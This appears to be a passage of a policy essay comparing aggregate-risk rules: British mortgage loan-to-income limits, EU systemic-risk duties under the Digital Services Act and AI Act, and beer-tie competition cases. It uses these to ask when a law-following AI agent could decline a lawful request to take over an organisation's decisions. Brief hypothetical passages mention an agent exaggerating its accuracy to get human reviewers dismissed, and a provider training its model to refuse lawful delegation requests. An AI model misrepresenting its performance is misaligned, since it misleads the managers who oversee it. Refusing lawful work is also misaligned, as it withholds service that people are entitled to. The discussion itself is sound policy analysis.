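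If the bank did exceed its quota, only the bank was in breach, and the couple's loan stayed valid. Under section 138E of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, breaking a rule of this kind is not a crime and does not make a transaction void or unenforceable. The PRA (2026) cites its general powers under the same Act as the basis for its mortgage rules. So the couple kept the flat and still had to repay the loan, while the PRA could take the matter up with the bank. This is sensible, because cancelling the loan would have hurt two people who had no way of knowing whether the bank had reached its quota.

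A law-following AI that approved mortgages for the bank would have had to decline loan 1,501, or offer less, unless it could expect enough ordinary loans to keep the bank within the limit. Like Filburn's wheat quota, the rule made an act unlawful because of how many similar acts had come before it. But Filburn's allotment limited his own farm's acreage, whereas the couple lost their loan because of what other people had borrowed.

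### The move to a limit on the whole market

The committee originally wanted to keep large loans to 15 per cent of all new mortgages in the country. Limiting every lender to 15 per cent achieves that, but usually holds the national share well below the target because some lenders make few large loans. Suppose two banks each make 10,000 mortgages. The first uses its whole quota of 1,500 large loans and the second makes only 300. Together they make 1,800 large loans out of 20,000, or 9 per cent. A 15 per cent limit on the two banks combined would allow 3,000, so the first could make another 1,200.

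The real market was similar. The cost-benefit analysis in the PRA's *Appendices to CP6/26* (2026) puts new mortgages at about 850,000 a year, of which about 76,000 on average, also roughly 9 per cent, were large.

In July 2025 the committee asked the regulators to let individual lenders exceed 15 per cent while keeping the whole market consistent with that figure. The PRA immediately offered lenders an opt-out from the old rule while it reviewed the policy. In April 2026 the PRA's *High loan to income lending* (2026) proposed to abolish the limit on each lender. The regulators have since adopted the change, according to the FCA's *The Financial Policy Committee's recommendation on loan to income ratios* (2026), so a lender that exceeds 15 per cent no longer breaches a rule by that fact alone. The PRA will publish the market's share of large loans every quarter.

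The April proposals explain what happens if the market's share goes too high. The regulators would first decide whether the excess was likely to last more than one quarter. If so, they would tell every lender above 15 per cent to cut its excess by a stated fraction each quarter, and lenders below 15 per cent would be expected not to go above it. A lender that starts with a share of *s* per cent and has to cut its excess by a fraction *f* each quarter may have a share of at most

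15 + (*s* − 15)(1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>

per cent after *k* quarterly cuts. In one of the PRA's examples, a lender at 17.5 per cent has to cut its excess by a sixth each quarter, so its ceiling falls to 17.1 per cent, then 16.8, then 16.5. The lenders furthest above 15 per cent make the largest cuts. None of them has to withdraw an offer it has already approved.

This version is fairer to borrowers, because a careful lender with many suitable applicants can use capacity that other lenders leave unused. It is also slower, because loans take months to complete and the data arrive later still. In the PRA's examples, the first reduced share appears three quarters after the quarter that revealed the problem. Lenders could add a lot of debt in that time during a fast boom, and they are already offering larger loans relative to income. *Santander raises loan-to-income ratio to six times salary* (Loc,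 2026) reported in November that Santander would lend up to six times income to first-time buyers earning at least £45,000, in line with several other large lenders.

A lender's duty is also less definite than it was. The PRA's rules require lenders to make large loans prudently, but it would publish any instructions to cut back as "expectations" on its website. An agent could not be sure that a court would treat a missed expectation as a breach of the rule on prudence. If the PRA had not asked for any cuts, the national total would give the agent no legal reason to refuse a large loan, even if the agent could see that total approaching 15 per cent.

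### Fixed caps and limits that change

A fixed cap on every loan is simpler. Since 2018, Dutch law has limited a mortgage to 100 per cent of the home's value, with a somewhat higher limit for energy-saving work. A loan officer can apply this cap with one valuation and no knowledge of any other loan, and two identical couples get the same answer. But a fixed cap does not limit how many people borrow the maximum, and a cap based on value rises with house prices.

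Ireland combines the two methods. In January 2023 its central bank limited mortgages to four times income for first-time buyers and three and a half times for people buying again. Lenders may exceed these limits for 15 per cent of their lending to each group, and borrowers who want a larger loan compete for that share.

Other limits change with the economy. In October 2013 New Zealand's central bank restricted loans above 80 per cent of a home's value to 10 per cent of a bank's new mortgage lending. It removed its loan-to-value restrictions in 2020, early in the pandemic, and restored them in March 2021 after house prices surged. A loan to a buyer with a 15 per cent deposit therefore counted towards a quota in 2019 but not in mid-2020. An agent applying such a rule would have to check the current version before each decision.

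The countercyclical capital buffer also changes with the economy, but it does not forbid any loan. Regulators require banks to hold more capital when credit is growing fast, and relax the requirement in a downturn so that banks can keep lending. Suppose a bank counts a £225,000 mortgage as £45,000 of risk-weighted assets. A buffer of 2 per cent then requires £900 of extra capital. The bank may charge slightly more for the mortgage, but neither the bank nor its agent has a duty to refuse it.

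### Effects, leakage and first-time buyers

The best evidence on the British limit comes from Peydró, Rodriguez-Tous and colleagues (2024), in *Macroprudential Policy, Mortgage Cycles, and Distributional Effects*. They used records of individual mortgages to compare lenders constrained by the 2014 limit with lenders that still had room under it. The constrained lenders made fewer large loans and charged more for them, and they cut lending to people on low incomes most sharply. Other lenders replaced only part of the lost lending. House prices then grew more slowly in areas that had relied on the constrained lenders. When prices weakened after the 2016 Brexit referendum, those areas did better, with fewer defaults.

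This supports the main argument for the limit, since less borrowing in good times seems to have made the later fall milder. But the 2016 price correction was small, so we still largely have to infer how much the limit would help in a severe crash.

Ireland's first limits, introduced in 2015, had similar effects. *The Anatomy of the Transmission of Macroprudential Policies* (Acharya, Bergant and colleagues, 2022) found that banks moved mortgage lending from poorer to richer borrowers and from cities to rural counties, which slowed house price growth in the most overheated places. The limits reduced the risk from mortgages, but they also encouraged the most affected banks to seek profit by taking more risk in their lending to companies and in the securities they bought.

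Borrowing can also move to lenders that a rule does not cover, which economists call leakage. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, studied British capital requirements between 1998 and 2007. When regulators raised the requirements, the banks they regulated lent less. British branches of foreign banks, which the requirements did not cover, lent more and offset about a third of the reduction. Leakage from a mortgage limit could be larger or smaller than this figure for capital requirements.

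The British mortgage limit also has gaps. A couple earning £50,000 could borrow £220,000 on a first mortgage and another £20,000 on a second loan secured on the same home. They would owe 4.8 times their income, but neither loan would count as large. Lenders' affordability checks may prevent some of this borrowing. The number of exempt small lenders could also grow, and the published total excludes their loans. The regulators plan to publish the share of all mortgages that the total covers, so a shift to exempt lenders should at least be visible.

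Much of the burden falls on first-time buyers, who took 54 per cent of large loans in the second quarter of 2025, according to the PRA. A couple earning £50,000 who could safely repay a loan of five times their income, but could borrow only just under 4.5 times, needed about £25,000 more in savings to buy the same home. Couples with wealthy parents could often find that money, so a limit intended to protect the whole economy fell hardest on people without family wealth. The PRA gives wider access for such buyers as one reason for its 2026 changes. That is a good reason to use the spare room under the national limit, though the same buyers would be among the most exposed if interest rates rose sharply.

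### The 701st request under a mortgage-style limit

An AI agent could easily obey a limit on delegation that worked like the 2014 mortgage rule. Suppose a regulator wanted people to keep deciding at least 30 per cent of applications in the region, and required every organisation to meet that figure. An agent working for a lender with 10,000 applications a year could decide 7,000 of them and would have to pass the next one to a member of staff, even if it was identical to the first. The agent would not need to know about the other 700 organisations, because the regulator would have turned the regional total into a number the agent could check in its own files.

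The 701st organisation could then delegate most of its decisions but not all of them. The first 700 would have to hand some decisions back to people. A mortgage limit applies only to new loans, but organisations decide new applications every year. A limit on new decisions would therefore not fall mainly on newcomers, unlike the Dutch and New Jersey permit rules, which did.

Under a limit like the 2026 version, the regulator would publish the region's total every quarter. The 701st organisation could delegate everything until the regulator called for cuts. An organisation whose agent decided every application might then have to cut the agent's share from 100 to 95 per cent in the first quarter, and further in later quarters. The agent would only have to follow the published figures.

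Somebody would still have to choose the 30 per cent. The Financial Policy Committee's 15 per cent was a judgement, even though the Committee could draw on records of debts, incomes and earlier crashes. A regulator of delegation would have much less evidence. It would also have to define a human decision carefully, because an organisation could otherwise meet the quota by paying someone to spend two seconds approving each of the agent's recommendations. No regulator has yet set such a limit for an AI agent.

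## Systemic-risk duties for large platforms and AI models in EU law

Two European Union laws require companies to identify, assess and reduce the "systemic risks" their products create. The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies this duty to large online platforms and search engines, and part of the AI Act applies it to developers of the most capable AI models. Both laws leave far more to the company than the 2014 British mortgage limit did. Lenders could obey that limit by counting their own loans, because regulators had already translated a national risk into a numerical limit. Under the EU laws, the posts or requests that add up to a systemic risk may all be lawful, and the people who make them take on no new duty.

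### Which services the DSA covers

The heaviest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026). To designate a service, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, only has to show that enough people use it, whereas US regulators who designate a financial firm have to argue that its failure could be dangerous. The Commission designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox around the end of August 2026, bringing the number of companies to 28, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*.

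Size matters because a small risk to each user can add up to a large total harm across many users. If a new autoplay setting seriously disturbs the sleep of one user in 1,000, it affects 20 people on a forum with 20,000 members and 45,000 on a service with 45 million users. Only the larger service has to study the setting under these rules, even if both made the same design choice.

The Digital Services Act's *Article 34* (2022) requires the provider to assess risks that come from the design of its service, from the way it functions or from the use people make of it. The provider must do this at least once a year, and again before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The article lists four families of risk:

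1. the spread of illegal content, such as scam advertisements or listings for unsafe toys
2. harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom of expression
3. harm to public debate, elections and public security
4. harm to public health, to children and to people's physical and mental well-being, and gender-based violence

In *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act*, Griffin (2025) calls these topics broad and ambiguous. The DSA article that lists them sets no numerical threshold for any of them, so a provider cannot tell from the text how much harm to public debate is too much.

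### How lawful posts add up

Only the first family depends on anybody breaking the law. Suppose a 15-year-old watches one video about dieting to the end. The platform's recommender, the software that chooses what each person sees next, treats this as a sign of interest. She sees 300 short videos a day, and after a few weeks the number about dieting has risen from three to 90. The videos, autoplay and the recommender are all lawful. Each video may be sensible, and its maker has no idea what else she watches.

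Under the DSA, the platform has to consider the 90 videos together. *Systemic risk*, an article in the trade publication PPC Land, explains that a single illegal post falls under content moderation, while the combined effect of a recommender, an advertising system and an interface is a systemic risk. This puts the duty on the only party that can see the combined effect. The video maker has no extra duty, unlike the butcher in the river cases, whom a court could order to stop because of what his neighbours were doing.

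Article 35 then requires the platform to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it has found. It might show fewer dieting videos in a row, switch off autoplay for children at night or offer a feed that does not learn from viewing habits. When choosing measures, it must pay particular attention to their effects on fundamental rights. Deleting every dieting video would reduce one risk but create another, because harm to freedom of expression is on the same list of risks. Measures under Article 35 may still reduce the reach of a video maker who has done nothing wrong, because they address the combined effect of many videos.

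An independent auditor checks the platform's compliance every year, at the platform's expense. The Commission can fine a provider up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

A company that adds up its own harms has an obvious reason to underestimate the total, much as opioid distributors had a reason to raise their own limits. Audits help somewhat. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, report that Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would push people to less safe alternatives. Its auditor rejected the argument and rated it non-compliant on protecting children for the second year running. But Scott and Jahangir also note that the reports do not show whether users are safe.

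### Enforcement up to December 2026

Many of the Commission's actions under the DSA have nothing to do with systemic risk, although news coverage tends to group them all together. The main actions compare as follows.

| Company | Subject | Duty | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Misleading verification badges, poor advertising records, researchers' access to data | Transparency | Fined €120 million; X is challenging the fine |
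| Meta | Tools for reporting illegal content and contesting moderation | Reporting and complaints | Commission accepted Meta's commitments |
| Temu | Illegal products | Assessing systemic risk | Fined €200 million; action plan accepted |
| AliExpress | Unsafe and counterfeit goods | Assessing and reducing systemic risk | Fined €550 million |
| Meta | Scam advertisements | Assessing and reducing systemic risk | Preliminary finding |
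| TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay and personalised feed | Assessing and reducing systemic risk | Preliminary findings |
| X | Sexualised images made with the Grok chatbot | Assessing and reducing systemic risk | Under investigation |

X received the first fine under the DSA in December 2025, and the US government has since announced that it will join the challenge to the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. The case is unlikely to settle how a platform should add up its risks, whatever the courts decide.

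The Temu decision is much more useful on that question. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes a test in which investigators bought products from the online marketplace. A very high share of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys contained excessive chemicals or had parts that could choke a child. Temu's risk assessment had relied on general information about online shopping and seriously underestimated how often customers would meet illegal goods. The assessment also failed to examine properly whether Temu's recommender and its payments to influencers spread those goods further. The Commission fined Temu €200 million for its inadequate assessment of the risks from all these goods, although each unsafe product was a matter for an individual seller.

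In October the Commission accepted Temu's plan to put this right. Temu will study its own platform and measure whether its precautions work (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law*, 2026). When the Commission announced a €550 million fine against AliExpress, the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that "scale is not an excuse" (Corder, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*, 2026). AliExpress called the fine disproportionate.

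Both fines concerned goods that were already illegal. Whether the Commission can penalise a platform for lawful features whose combined effect is harmful is a harder question, and its action on such features is still at an early stage. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), an overview for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes preliminary findings about infinite scroll, autoplay and personalised recommendations at TikTok, Facebook and Instagram. In November the Commission told TikTok to change its feed because of a "rabbit hole effect", according to *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (Euronews, 2026). That finding is also preliminary, so TikTok can still contest it.

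Two other cases illustrate the weakness of self-assessment. In December the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had identified the risk of scam advertisements but done too little about it. The risk stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual reports, according to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026). In the Grok case, users made and spread at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children on X in late 2025 and early 2026, according to Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). Scott and Jahangir note that X's latest assessment still treats such images mostly as something people make elsewhere. A company that can overlook a harm this visible could more easily overlook one that builds up slowly.

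### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The AI Act borrows the term "systemic risk" but defines it differently. It applies the term to general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task and which suppliers use to build agents. The definition, which accompanies the text of the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, has three parts:

1. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
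2. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole".
3. It must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", for example from a model's developer to suppliers of agents and on to their customers.

The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train it. The Commission can also designate a model below that line, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* explains. A common estimate of training compute is

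*C* ≈ 6*PD*,

where *P* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* is the number of word fragments in its training data. A model with 200 billion values, trained on 10 trillion fragments, needs about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and crosses the line. A model half that size, trained on the same data, does not.

This number measures how much computing went into the model and stays the same whether one organisation uses it or 701 do. When the Commission itself designates a model, however, one of its criteria is market reach. The law presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

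Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, the company that develops the model and puts it on the market, to test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The provider must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply (European Commission, 2025).

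The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and evaluate a model itself. If an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the provider to reduce the risk. It can also ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

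The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, mostly changed other parts of the Act. It added a ban on apps that generate fake nude images and postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, many of them to 2 December 2027, but it did not postpone the duties of model providers. Providers can still demonstrate compliance through an approved code of practice, a European technical standard or other adequate means, according to the amended text reproduced in the EU AI Act's *General-purpose AI models*.

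### The Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turned Article 55 into detailed steps. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the Code, and they describe it as a voluntary tool in their *Statement from the Chairs and Vice-Chairs* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. By August 2025, its signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign but remained bound by the Act.

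Signatories agree to identify the systemic risks of a model, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and decide whether it is acceptable. If a risk is unacceptable, the signatory adds safeguards and repeats the process. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises this as a cycle that continues until every identified risk is acceptable. The signatory may not go ahead with the model until then.

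Every signatory must assess four risks. One is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and another is help with large cyber-attacks. The other two sound closer to gradual disempowerment, but neither covers it well.

The Code defines loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". In the region with 700 delegations, any organisation can still switch off its agent, though it would then struggle to process applications because its staff have gone. This dependence on an agent that follows instructions differs from the causes the Code gives for loss of control, such as deception and power-seeking, which involve a model acting against human direction.

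Harmful manipulation means the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or at people who make important decisions. An agent that honestly decides loan applications doesn't distort anyone's beliefs. Its conduct might count as harmful manipulation if it exaggerated its accuracy and so persuaded managers to dismiss their reviewers, but the 701st request does not depend on such exaggeration.

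Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They list possible risks under five headings, the last of which is "risks to society as a whole". They must consider examples that include risks to "democratic processes" and to economic security, and risks from "concentration of power". They then examine the nature and source of each listed risk and decide whether it is systemic.

### Could the gradual loss of human decision-making qualify?

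The Code gives three essential characteristics of a systemic risk, taken from the Act's definition, and six that merely contribute.

| Characteristic | Does the gradual loss of human decision-making fit? |
|---|---|
| Specific to high-impact capabilities (essential) | Doubtful, since a modest model can decide many applications |
| Significant impact on the EU market (essential) | Yes, if delegation becomes widespread |
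| Can spread at scale across the value chain (essential) | Yes, through suppliers that build agents on one model |
| Grows with capability | Yes |
| Grows with reach | Yes |
| Develops quickly | Probably not |
| Sets off other risks or chain reactions | Plausibly, if each delegation makes the next one harder to avoid |
| Hard to reverse | Yes, once experienced staff have left |
| A few actors or events can trigger it | No, it needs many contributors |

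A provider that wanted to include this risk would find good support in the Code, which lists the "level of human oversight" and the number of business users as possible sources of systemic risk. Companies are also to consider current adoption rates, so they need not wait for the full harm to occur. Signatories are meant to read the Code in light of its purpose, which favours including a serious risk that the Code does not name.

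The word "specific" makes the definition hard to apply here. If a lender can hand its decisions to a cheap model that is two years behind the best, the risk does not depend on high-impact capabilities. The models that the definition covers also change over time, because a model that was among the most advanced in 2025 may be ordinary by late 2026. One reply is that only a very capable general model can also take over the jobs that displaced loan officers would move to, as Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to do. On that view, the risk to society as a whole depends on advanced capabilities, even though each individual delegation does not. This argument is reasonable, but a company's lawyer could easily contest it.

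Another problem arises when many providers supply the models. Signatories assess risks "stemming from the model", meaning their own model. If 20 providers' models each ran 35 of the 700 delegations, each provider could conclude that its 5 per cent share did not create a systemic risk. The Code suggests market analysis and forecasts of general trends, so a provider can hardly claim not to know the total. But the Code has no equivalent of *Woodyear*, in which the court ordered a defendant to stop discharging blood into a stream even though its share of the blood was tiny.

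A provider that accepted the risk would still have to decide when it became unacceptable. For the four named risks, signatories set levels that depend mainly on what the model can do, so those levels would not change when another organisation signed up to use it. For other risks, signatories may choose different criteria. A provider could use the share of applications in a region that people still decide, but no provider has evidence to justify a particular figure.

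A provider could therefore reasonably treat the loss of human decision-making as a systemic risk under the Code. The Commission is much less likely to be able to fault a provider for leaving it out, because it is arguable whether the statutory definition covers this loss, and the threshold would be a guess.

### The 701st request and the model provider

If the region were in the EU, the DSA would place no duty on the 701st organisation, because a lender or benefits office that decides applications is not a very large online platform. The DSA is more relevant to a designated service such as ChatGPT, whose provider must assess risks from how people use it. Unfair decisions by organisations that rely on the service could count as a risk to fundamental rights. But none of the DSA's four categories of systemic risk explicitly includes a shortage of people able to overrule an agent.

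Under the AI Act, a provider could build refusals into its model. The Code gives training a model "to refuse certain requests" as an example of a safeguard, and signatories tell the Commission's AI Office which topics a model should refuse. A provider that concluded mass delegation was a systemic risk could train its model to refuse to take over all of an organisation's decisions unless the organisation kept some trained reviewers, and report this to the AI Office as a safeguard.

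The agent would then be following its provider's policy. The request would still be lawful, and another provider could accept it. The first provider might prefer a milder safeguard, such as a licence that requires customers to keep two reviewers or a tool that sends a sample of applications to staff. Safeguards must be proportionate, and a flat refusal would deprive applicants of quicker answers while the work went to rival models.

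An agent might find firmer legal ground for refusing in the duties that the Omnibus postponed. The AI Act classes as high-risk many systems used to choose among job applicants, judge whether people can repay loans and decide who receives public benefits, which are the decisions in the 701st request. From 2 December 2027, an organisation that uses such a system must assign its oversight to competent, trained people with the necessary authority. If the 701st organisation planned to dismiss everyone who could oversee the system, a law-following AI could refuse because the organisation would be breaking the law. An organisation that kept such people could still lawfully delegate the decisions, however many others in the region had already done so.

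## Beer-supply contracts: when one ordinary contract is void because of all the others

Under European competition law, an ordinary contract can be void because many other firms have signed similar ones. The leading cases involve contracts in which a publican agrees to buy beer from only one brewery, known as exclusive purchasing or a "tie". In return, the brewery usually offers a cheap loan, equipment or a building to rent. The brewery can plan its production around guaranteed sales, and the publican can open a pub with less money.

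One tie does little harm, because a rival brewery can sell to the pub next door. But if most pubs are tied for years, a new brewery may find too few untied pubs to cover its costs, and drinkers will have less choice. In its guidelines on agreements between suppliers and buyers, the European Commission (2022) points out that a tie can be in one customer's interest even though all the ties together leave customers worse off. Organisations that delegate decisions to AI agents can be in much the same position.

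Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between firms that may affect trade between member states and whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Such agreements are void unless they bring benefits, such as better distribution, that meet the article's conditions for an exception. Breweries do not usually sign beer-supply contracts in order to restrict competition, so a court has to look at the effect and decide whether to consider one contract or all of them together.

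### A café in Belgium

In 1963 the Brasserie de Haecht, a Belgian brewery, lent money and equipment to the owners of a café, who promised to buy only from the brewery. It later sued them for breaking the promise. The owners replied that their contracts were void because similar ones tied cafés all over Belgium and kept foreign beer out.

The European Court of Justice first heard from its advocate general, an independent adviser who proposes an answer before the judges decide. Roemer (1967) reported in *Opinion of Mr advocate-general Roemer* that Belgium had some 300 networks of tied cafés. He thought a single network could hardly have an appreciable effect on trade between countries, but all of them together might. The Treaty's rule against abusing a dominant position would not help, because no brewery was dominant. Examining each contract separately would therefore leave a serious gap in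 the law.

The judges held in *S A Brasserie de Haecht v Consorts Wilkin-Janssen* (1967) that a court cannot examine a contract "in isolation from its economic and legal context". Courts could therefore consider the combined effect of all the contracts, but the ruling did not settle which of 300 breweries' contracts should be void.

### The two steps in *Delimitis*

In *Stergios Delimitis v Henninger Bräu AG* (1991), the European Court of Justice set out a test for beer-supply contracts. Delimitis had rented a pub in Frankfurt from the brewery Henninger. He had to buy at least 132 hectolitres of its beer a year (about 23,000 pints) or pay a penalty. After he left, the brewery kept DM 6,032 of his deposit to cover rent, the penalty and other costs. He sued to recover it, arguing that the contract was void. The German appeal court mentioned an estimate that about 60 per cent of the country's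 outlets were tied to a brewery, and asked the Court of Justice how to judge one contract among so many.

The Court's answer has two steps:

1. **Is the market hard to enter?** The judge looks at the national market for beer sold in pubs and restaurants, and considers how many outlets are tied, for how long and for how much beer. A high total is not enough. A newcomer might still be able to buy an existing brewery along with its pubs, open new pubs or sell through independent wholesalers. If the ties do not close the market, none of them is unlawful on this ground.
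2. **Do this brewery's contracts contribute significantly to closing it?** The judge considers the brewery's market share, the number of pubs it ties and the length of its contracts. A small brewery that ties pubs for many years may contribute as much as a larger one that regularly releases them.

Article 101 prohibits a tie only if the answer to both questions is yes. If a judge can then separate the prohibited clauses from the rest of the contract, only those clauses are void. Delimitis might therefore have escaped the penalty for buying too little beer but still have owed rent. The Court left the outcome to the German judges, who also had to consider a clause that let him buy beer from other member states. The Court said such a clause keeps a contract outside the prohibition if it gives foreign beer a real chance, but a high minimum purchase could make the clause worthless.

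### Thresholds and a worked example

The Commission published rough market-share thresholds in its 2014 notice on agreements of minor importance to make the test more predictable, and repeated them in its 2022 guidelines. It normally disregards an agreement between a supplier and a buyer if each has no more than 15 per cent of its market and the agreement does not aim to restrict competition. Where parallel networks of contracts restrict competition, the threshold falls to 5 per cent. In the notice, the Commission considers a cumulative effect unlikely if the networks cover less than 30 per cent of the market. For retail outlets, the guidelines raise this to 40 per cent if every supplier's market share is below 30 per cent.

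If a brewery has a market share *s* and sells a fraction *t* of its beer through tied pubs, it ties *st* of the market. Suppose five breweries sell 65 per cent of the beer and use ten-year ties, the usual length in their country, with pubs that own their premises. Other breweries sell the remaining 35 per cent without ties.

| Brewery | Market share | Sold through tied pubs | Share of market tied | Are its ties prohibited? |
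|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28% | 75% | 21% | Probably |
| B | 20% | 80% | 16% | Probably |
| C | 10% | 70% | 7% | Probably |
| D | 4% | 75% | 3% | Probably not |
| E | 3% | 100% | 3% | Probably not |
| **Total** | **65%** | | **50%** | |

The total is above both 30 and 40 per cent, so a judge would ask whether a newcomer could enter the market another way. The last column assumes that a newcomer could not, and that the ties do not bring enough benefits to qualify for the exception. On those assumptions, a publican tied to A could buy beer elsewhere, but one tied to D under an identical contract could not. If A gave up its ties, the total would fall to 29 per cent, and B's and C's contracts would probably become lawful without any change to their terms.

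English judges have accepted that a tie's validity can change in this way. Estates Gazette's *Passmore v Morland plc and others* reports a dispute over a tied pub in which the tenant argued that later events could not make a void contract valid. The court rejected his claim because a tie that breaks the law when a company with a large network holds it may be harmless when a company with a small network does.

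The figures are only a guide, and the notice does not bind national authorities or courts. But the European Court of Justice has protected small suppliers in a similar way. *Estación de Servicio Pozuelo 4* (2014) concerned a long exclusive contract between a petrol station and a supplier with under 3 per cent of the market, where three other suppliers together had about 70 per cent. The Court held that the prohibition did not apply to the contract unless it lasted manifestly longer than was usual in that market.

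An EU regulation also exempts ties of up to five years if neither party has more than 30 per cent of its market. It exempts longer ties if the brewery owns the pub, so a contract like Delimitis's might well be exempt today. The Commission or a national competition authority can withdraw the exemption when parallel networks close a market, but only for the future. An ordinary court cannot withdraw it. A law-following AI negotiating for brewery A could therefore sign four-year ties today, but would have to stop if the authority withdrew the exemption.

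### Contracts that are easy to leave

The European Court of Justice's *Neste Markkinointi* (2000) concerned petrol stations in Finland. One operator, Yötuuli, had agreed in 1986 to sell only one supplier's fuel for ten years, after which it could leave on a year's notice. In June 1998 it gave about a week's notice. Neste, which had taken over the contract, sued for compensation, and Yötuuli replied that the contract was void. The Finnish court had found that exclusive contracts closed off most of the market.

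The Court of Justice nevertheless held that contracts which a station could end at any time on a year's notice were not prohibited, because they made up a very small part of Neste's network, 27 of its 573 stations. A petrol station normally sells only one brand, so the length of its commitment matters more than the promise of exclusivity. A year also gives both sides reasonable time to prepare for a change of brand.

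The Commission had objected that dividing one supplier's network into harmful and harmless contracts was arbitrary. The judges replied that the notice period was an objective basis for the division, and that dividing the network avoided striking down contracts that did little to close the market. Their reasoning is convincing for petrol, where a supplier can compete for a station as soon as its contract ends. It would be less convincing if nearly all of Neste's contracts had been in the harmless group, since stations might still have been slow to leave.

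A right to end a contract also matters less if nobody uses it. In *Langnese Iglo GmbH v Commission of the European Communities* (1995), a lower EU court considered exclusive ice cream contracts that could be ended on six months' notice. In practice they lasted about two and a half years, and the court held that they fell within the prohibition.

### Standard Oil and the American retreat

American courts once went further against exclusive contracts. In *Standard Oil Co. v. United States* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court considered contracts that required independent dealers in seven western states to buy all their needs of certain products from Standard Oil of California. The company sold 23 per cent of the region's petrol, but its exclusive contracts with independent stations covered only 6.7 per cent of it. The Court still held that the contracts violated section 3 of the Clayton Act, which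 forbids exclusive deals that may substantially lessen competition. Standard's main rivals used similar contracts, and the Court did not require detailed proof that competition had suffered. In *Richfield Oil Corp. v. United States* (1952), it affirmed a judgment against another oil company because the issues were substantially the same.

The Court changed course in *Tampa Electric v. Nashville Coal* (1961), when it upheld a 20-year contract to supply a power company's coal. The contract covered less than 1 per cent of the relevant market, and the judges called for a fuller assessment of its probable effect on competition. American courts now usually expect a defendant's own exclusive contracts to close off a much larger share of the market, often around 40 per cent. On that approach, brewery C's contracts in the example would probably stand, however many pubs its rivals had tied.

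### Losing a contract because of what rivals signed

A brewery can object that it is losing its contracts because of other people's conduct, since it had no say in how many pubs its rivals tied to their own beer. The advocate general in *Delimitis* described such contracts as falling under the prohibition "because of factors unconnected with the agreement in question", and said the parties generally do not know these factors in any detail (opinion reproduced on lagen.nu).

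Roemer considered a similar complaint in 1967 and replied that a brewery needs only a rough idea of the total, which large producers get from market research. He also pointed out that liability which depends on a person's state of mind, as in tort and criminal law, would not arise from a total unknown to that person. A contract can be void, however, even if neither party knew about the other contracts. According to *Sa Brasserie De Haecht v Wilkin-Janssen* (1973), such a contract is void from the start, so a brewery may find that it never had the rights it relied on.

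The significant-contribution test answers much of this complaint. It spares the small breweries that know least about the market and holds the others responsible for their part in closing it. Brewery C, with 7 per cent of the market tied, did help to keep newcomers out, which makes its loss easier to justify. But that loss still depends on A, because C's contracts would be valid if A had tied fewer pubs.

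The test can also spare every brewery. Suppose that 20 breweries each have 4 per cent of the market and sell three-quarters of their beer through tied pubs. Together they tie 60 per cent of the market, but each is below the 5 per cent threshold. The Commission's guidelines treat a cumulative effect as unlikely in a market with so many suppliers. That is reasonable for beer because the 20 breweries still compete with one another, although a new brewery trying to enter the market might disagree.

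### The 701st request and the limits of competition law

The beer cases show that an ordinary act can be unlawful because of similar acts by others, even when no authority has set a quota in advance. Filburn knew his allotment before he sowed, but a brewery may have to estimate from market data whether its next exclusivity clause is lawful. A law-following AI could make that estimate for the brewery and refuse to add the clause if it honestly predicted that a court would hold it void.

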